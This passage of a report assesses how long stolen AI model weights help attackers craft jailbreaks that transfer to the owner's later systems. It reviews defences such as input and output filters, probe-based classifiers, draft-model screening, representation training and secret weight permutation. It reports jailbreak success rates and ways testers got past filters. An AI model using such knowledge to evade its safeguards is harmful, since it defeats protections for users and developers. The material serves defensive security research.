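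Stolen weights are most useful for making optimised attacks, which neither study tested. Meade and colleagues tested them and found that strings made on one size of Llama 2 failed on the other, although many hardly worked even on the model they were made on. The prediction that the thief's advantage mostly disappears therefore has moderate support, but any exact transfer rate for a leading model would be a guess.

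### A new architecture or input method

Changing a model's basic architecture normally requires a new pretraining run, so the stolen copy should be no more useful than in the previous case. No published experiment appears to have changed the architecture while keeping the data and post-training the same. The best substitute is evidence from attacks transferred between different developers' models, which probably differ in architecture as well as in data and post-training. Attacks in ordinary language often still work on another developer's model, though optimised strings usually don't.

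A new architecture may also split text into tokens differently. An optimised string can depend on its exact tokens, so it is plausible, though not measured, that this would break the string while barely affecting a persuasive paragraph.

An owner might let an existing language model accept pictures by adding an encoder and a projector, without training a new base model. Text attacks might then carry over about as well as they do after new post-training, which would fit Gupta and colleagues' results for vision-language models that share a language model.

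A thief with a text-only copy can't test image attacks on it. Image attacks developed on a copy with an older projector will probably fail on a later system with a new one, because image jailbreaks rarely transfer between projectors. The evidence for this is fairly good, but there is little comparable evidence about new audio or video inputs.

### How long would stolen weights stay useful?

Stolen weights may remain useful against later models because a thief could study them for years and learn how a family of models works, not just collect prompts that break one of them. Developers may reuse safety data and training methods in later models, which could then have related weaknesses even if the old prompts fail.

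Some published results support the idea that attacks made with stolen weights could work on the owner's later systems. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's correction for one type of jailbreak also weakened other types, so measurements of a model's internals can reveal something that applies beyond a single prompt. The *REPRO* paper's attacks on Grok-2 often needed only small changes to work on later versions, and the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 in the second Gray Swan competition transferred well to other models. A stolen leading model might therefore be a good source of attacks because it is hard to break.

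None of these results shows that attacks made with stolen weights would work better on later systems than attacks made without them. The competitors who broke Opus 4.5, for example, didn't have its weights. Studying one model's internal workings might help someone attack its successor, but so might studying an open model.

The argument for rapid decay relies heavily on the availability of open models. Banerjee points out that stolen weights add little if open models are only a few months behind. Banerjee was writing about the price of stolen weights, but the point applies to attacks as well. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that once the owner has pretrained a new model, the stolen weights would be at most slightly better than the best open model for developing attacks on it.

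Many attackers also don't need weights. FAR.AI's automated toolkit cheaply found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 without them, though it found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Stolen weights would help an attacker most against those two models. But FAR.AI tested each developer's safeguards as a whole, so part of that resistance may come from defences that wouldn't be stolen with the weights and that the owner can change at any time.

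The argument that stolen weights lose their value is better supported for particular attacks, while the argument that they keep it concerns understanding, which no published experiment has measured. The weights probably lose value in steps, with the largest loss at a new pretraining run. You can't tell from a release's name whether there has been a new run, but you might be able to tell from the model's answers. Among Chang and colleagues' 75 small pretraining runs, refusal rates on 50 random prompts identified the right run 98% of the time, although every model had received the same kind of post-training.

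Developers could measure the decay themselves by replaying attacks found on their retired checkpoints against their later models and the complete services around them. If any have done so, the results aren't public.

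## What can a developer change after a theft, and how much would it help?

Once attackers are using an exploit, a software developer can usually find and fix the flaw behind it. The owner of a stolen AI model has no such flaw to fix, and can only change the live service so that attacks prepared on the stolen copy stop working.

### Patching and retraining

A patch stops nearly all exploits of the flaw it fixes. In Chen and colleagues' Java tests, exploits almost never worked on versions without the flaw. The developer can read the corrected code and see why the exploit fails.

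Retraining changes many weights at once, and nobody can confirm that a weakness is gone by reading them. The developer can replay known attacks on the new model, but even if those all fail, attacks nobody has tried may still work.

The owner of an online model can deliver a change to every customer at once, whereas a software patch protects only the people who install it. Android fixes, for example, can take months to reach a phone.

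### New filters

The filters around the model are the quickest thing to change, because the developer can replace them without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes separate filters for inputs and outputs. Each is a language model trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Attackers later found ways past filters that judge the question and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement, which reads each answer together with its question. The first stage is a linear probe, which uses very little computation. It calculates a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations as the model writes, and sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a second filter built from a small Claude model.

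The table compares four designs. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One filter reading both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 28% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
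| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The savings in computing are clear, but the gain in security is less certain. A single jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28 per million, which is above the separate filters' rate of 19 per million. More encouragingly, about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final design produced no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Participants in the paid testing programme also found none for the two-stage design without the probe, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

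These testers knew they were attacking a filtered system, but they had only query access. A thief with the main model's weights could compute the activations that the probe takes as input, though not the probe's score. The published tests don't cover an attacker with that advantage.

Filters can also make a successful jailbreak less useful, because attackers have to disguise their questions and the model's answers. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a hard science test, but it scored 32% and 49% when Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises. The main limitation is that a filter covers only certain harms, so one built for weapons questions won't stop a prompt injection that makes an agent leak someone's email.

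According to Davies, resistance to jailbreaks has improved recently mostly because developers invested in separate filters and extra training, and greater model capability contributed little. A developer can therefore make attacks much harder without waiting for a more capable model.

### Responding to a newly found attack

Anthropic says it can often fix a newly found jailbreak in 1 to 10 days by adjusting its filters. An attack that exposes a more basic weakness may need a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months.

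To test the faster response, the company split about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks on its filters into an older and a newer half. A language model wrote variations on the older attacks, and the company trained a new filter on them. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days longer.

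The new filter also blocked more harmless material, with false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%. The second half of the attacks came later, but the attackers were still targeting the old filters. So the test shows that a filter can generalise from known attacks to similar ones, but not how well it would stop people trying to get past it.

The owner also has to learn about an attack before responding. Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for reports of jailbreaks, hires firms to monitor forums and black markets, and checks traffic afterwards with more powerful filters. The first two would not reveal an attack that a thief developed and kept secret. Anthropic expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available no more than one day in every five to ten, but this forecast doesn't cover private ones.

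Ten days may be soon enough for the misuse Anthropic had in mind, because Anthropic assumes that someone making a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but it would be too late for a prompt injection that steals a customer's data in one attempt. The report lists two scenarios for theft of the weights, and in both, people use the stolen model directly rather than to prepare attacks on the service.

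### Screening prompts with small models

Transfer can also help the defender. If a jailbreak made for a large model also works on a small one, the owner can try each prompt on the small model first. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, tested this with models of 125 and 135 million parameters, hundreds of times smaller than the largest models they protected.

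The small model writes 20 draft answers to a prompt, and a standard safety filter checks each one. If the filter marks more than 15% of them as unsafe, the prompt never reaches the large model. The drafts can be poor, since no customer sees them. Harmless prompts almost never produce an unsafe draft, so the threshold can be low enough to catch a jailbreak that works on only some of the drafts.

On average, the method reduced missed jailbreaks by 32.4% compared with the same filter reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for one automated attack method, whose attacks had usually transferred well to the small models, and 7.7% for the other, whose attacks mostly hadn't. This screening might therefore miss an attack fitted closely to a stolen model.

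On average, the method missed 17.4% fewer jailbreaks than a filter that reads the large model's actual answer, but the results varied so much that it must have done worse in some combinations. It detected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the large model's full answer took from several seconds to more than five minutes.

All three approaches accepted about 98% of harmless prompts. Blocking the other 2% would be a high error rate for a busy service. By comparison, Anthropic's newest filters refused 0.05% of its real traffic, although the two figures come from different kinds of prompts.

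Cai and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the screening. They argue that it would be difficult to find a prompt that breaks the large model without affecting the small one, because the two models split text into different tokens. That argument applies mainly to attacks that search token by token, and less to attacks written in ordinary language.

### Further safety training

The owner can also train the model to refuse more reliably. This costs far less than pretraining, but Chang and colleagues' results suggest that many attacks prepared on the stolen copy would still work.

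Tan and colleagues tested a stronger intervention, which was to add reinforcement learning based on human preferences to fine-tuning. They optimised attacks on eight pretrained models and tried them on fine-tuned versions with and without this extra training. On average, the extra training reduced the joint transfer rate from 75% to 67%. Adding examples of harmful requests with proper refusals to the fine-tuning data lowered the rate by a similar amount, from 75% to 65% across four models.

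These attacks weren't revised in response to the new training, so even attackers who knew nothing about it kept most of their success. The improvements Davies describes suggest that larger companies may do better with more data and repeated testing. But safety training can weaken a model's other abilities, as it did in Liu and colleagues' test, where a small Qwen model became worse at classification.

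### Training a model to be unlike others

Ordinary safety training teaches a model which requests to refuse. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to remove similarity between models, which may help attacks transfer. It trains the defended model to represent harmful prompts differently from a second model, called the anchor.

Their similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, is related in spirit to the one Angell and colleagues used. For each model, it records how alike the representations of every pair of prompts are, then compares the two sets of results. A score of 1 means that the models organise the prompts in the same way, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. The training combines several goals:

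total loss = γ × similarity to the anchor + penalties for weak refusals and for changes to harmless behaviour

Training minimises this total, and γ sets how strongly it pushes the two models apart. The method trains a small set of added weights on 30 harmful prompts and no jailbreaks. This takes 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and doesn't slow the finished model.

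The team tested five defended models on 2,000 optimised attacks, 100 from each of 20 source models. Two of the models resisted every attack, and at most 1.1% of attacks succeeded on any of the other three. The success rate fell most on Mistral 7B, where it had been 36% before the defence. This table compares AnchorRep with four earlier defences that also alter a model's internal representations.

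| Defence on Mistral 7B | Attacks that transferred | Harmless requests given garbled answers | Change in harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | not given | not applicable |
| RMU | 33.9% | 0.4% | +0.2 points |
| RepBend | 1.9% | 10.0% | +9.9 points |
| CRL | 1.8% | 33.6% | +17.6 points |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.0% | 22.1% | −2.4 points |
| AnchorRep | 1.0% | 0% | +4.1 points |

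AnchorRep's advantage was much smaller on Llama 3 8B. On that model, RMU let 1.0% of attacks transfer, garbled 0.1% of harmless answers and barely changed refusals. Wertheizer and colleagues say only AnchorRep met all their targets, but one target was no garbled answers at all, which RMU narrowly missed.

The most relevant result for a theft comes from 100 attacks made on the model being defended. These 100 were apparently made before the defence was added, as a thief's would be, because all the targets faced the same 2,000 attacks. With the defence in place, no more than 2% of the 100 worked on any of the five models.

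People checked each apparent jailbreak and didn't count answers that were fluent but useless to an attacker, such as descriptions of an invented device. Such answers were common enough to get a name in the paper, "hollow compliance". The low rates depend on people correctly recognising them.

It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from training the models to differ. When the team removed that goal on Mistral by setting γ to zero, still no attacks transferred, but the model refused 32 percentage points more harmless requests. With a small γ, the increase was 76 points. In this test at least, the other training goals were enough to stop transfer, and the right γ kept the model usable. The owner has to find that value separately for each model.

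The researchers also tested the defence against attackers with full access to the defended weights. They tried five attack methods on each of the five models, and the defence reduced the success rate in 21 of the 25 combinations and raised it in none. One method, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, still succeeded 42% of the time on Llama 3, down from 50% without the defence. Another, which feeds numbers directly into the model, succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models. Customers of an online service can't use that method.

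### A secret change before fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues propose a defence for a company that fine-tunes a base model an attacker also has. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly rearranges the base model's weights. It reorders some internal units, and multiplies some of the numbers used in attention (the part of the model that relates words to each other) while dividing others to compensate. If θ is the original set of weights and k is the secret key that determines the changes, the transformed weights η_k(θ) must satisfy:

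f(x; η_k(θ)) = f(x; θ) for every input x

The model therefore answers every prompt as before, including any text attack, so rearranging a finished model's weights without further training would not protect it from these attacks. Protection can appear only after fine-tuning, which starts from a different arrangement of weights and may lead to a different model.

The team tested this against an optimised attack of its own, made on the original base model. The next table gives joint transfer rates, with averages calculated from the results for four base models.

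| Defence | Llama 2 7B | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 75.4% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 69.6% | 75.4% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 64.8% | 71.7% |
| Refusal examples in fine-tuning | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 54.6% | 58.8% |
| Secret change before fine-tuning | 18.2% | 25.2% |

The new defence did far better than the others, with no noticeable loss of performance on ordinary tasks. But about a quarter of the attacks still worked, and the team had designed the defence specifically to counter this attack.

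It isn't obvious why this works. Reordering units should make little difference, because standard training treats a unit the same way wherever it is. Rescaling can change how strongly training affects different weights, so it may provide most of the protection. The main results are for both changes together, so they don't show how much each one helps.

The defence depends on keeping the key and the transformed model secret. Attackers who knew the method but had to guess the key gained little. The best of ten guesses had an average success rate of 29.9%, and each guess took about 12 hours on a graphics processor. The researchers concede that someone with the protected weights could in principle recover an approximate key, but didn't test this. An owner could use the method after an old base model is stolen, but a second theft might undo the protection.

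Circuit Breakers let through about 1% of attacks on Mistral in Wertheizer and colleagues' test, but more than half in this one. The two tests used different attacks and mostly different models. A low transfer rate for one kind of optimised attack is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low for another. The same caution applies to AnchorRep's results, which come from attack methods other than Tan and colleagues'.

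### A new pretraining run

Pretraining a new model is the most expensive of these changes, and it removes most of the advantage a stolen copy has over any other similar model. A new run doesn't make the new model hard to attack, as the Gemma results showed, so the owner would still need new filters and safety training. A theft alone seems a poor reason to pay for a new run, but an owner who already plans one could bring it forward.

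### Retiring the exposed version

Withdrawing the stolen checkpoint removes the thief's easiest target. This takes little computing if a replacement is ready. The main burden falls on customers, who have to retest their products with a model that may behave differently. The developer may not be able to withdraw copies on customers' own devices, and withdrawal does nothing to protect a successor built on the same base model.

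### Changing the weights during a theft

Another proposal is to act before the thief has the whole model. Copying a very large model over a network takes time, so the owner could disrupt a theft by repeatedly rearranging the weights on the server in ways that don't change the model's answers. Pieces copied at different times then wouldn't fit together. Brown and colleagues, who assessed this idea in January 2026, trace it to a 2023 proposal by Shlegeris.

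The aim is to make the stolen copy unusable, not to stop attacks from transferring. If the thief still assembles a working model, it responds to every prompt as the owner's does, so any text attack found on it should also work on the owner's service.

Brown and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it and found a way to undo the rearrangement. Recovering useful weights from one layer of a small model took little computing, although rebuilding the entire model this way seemed much harder. The defence might therefore delay a thief, but the paper doesn't recommend relying on it.

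The team considered watermarks more promising. The owner hides a code in each copy's weights that records when and where that copy was running. Adding the code takes about a tenth of a second for one layer, and in the team's test it remained fully readable after further training. An owner who later obtains the stolen model could learn which copy leaked, and so which version to retire first, but the watermark can't prevent a theft or weaken an attack. The team didn't test whether a thief who knew about the watermark could remove it.
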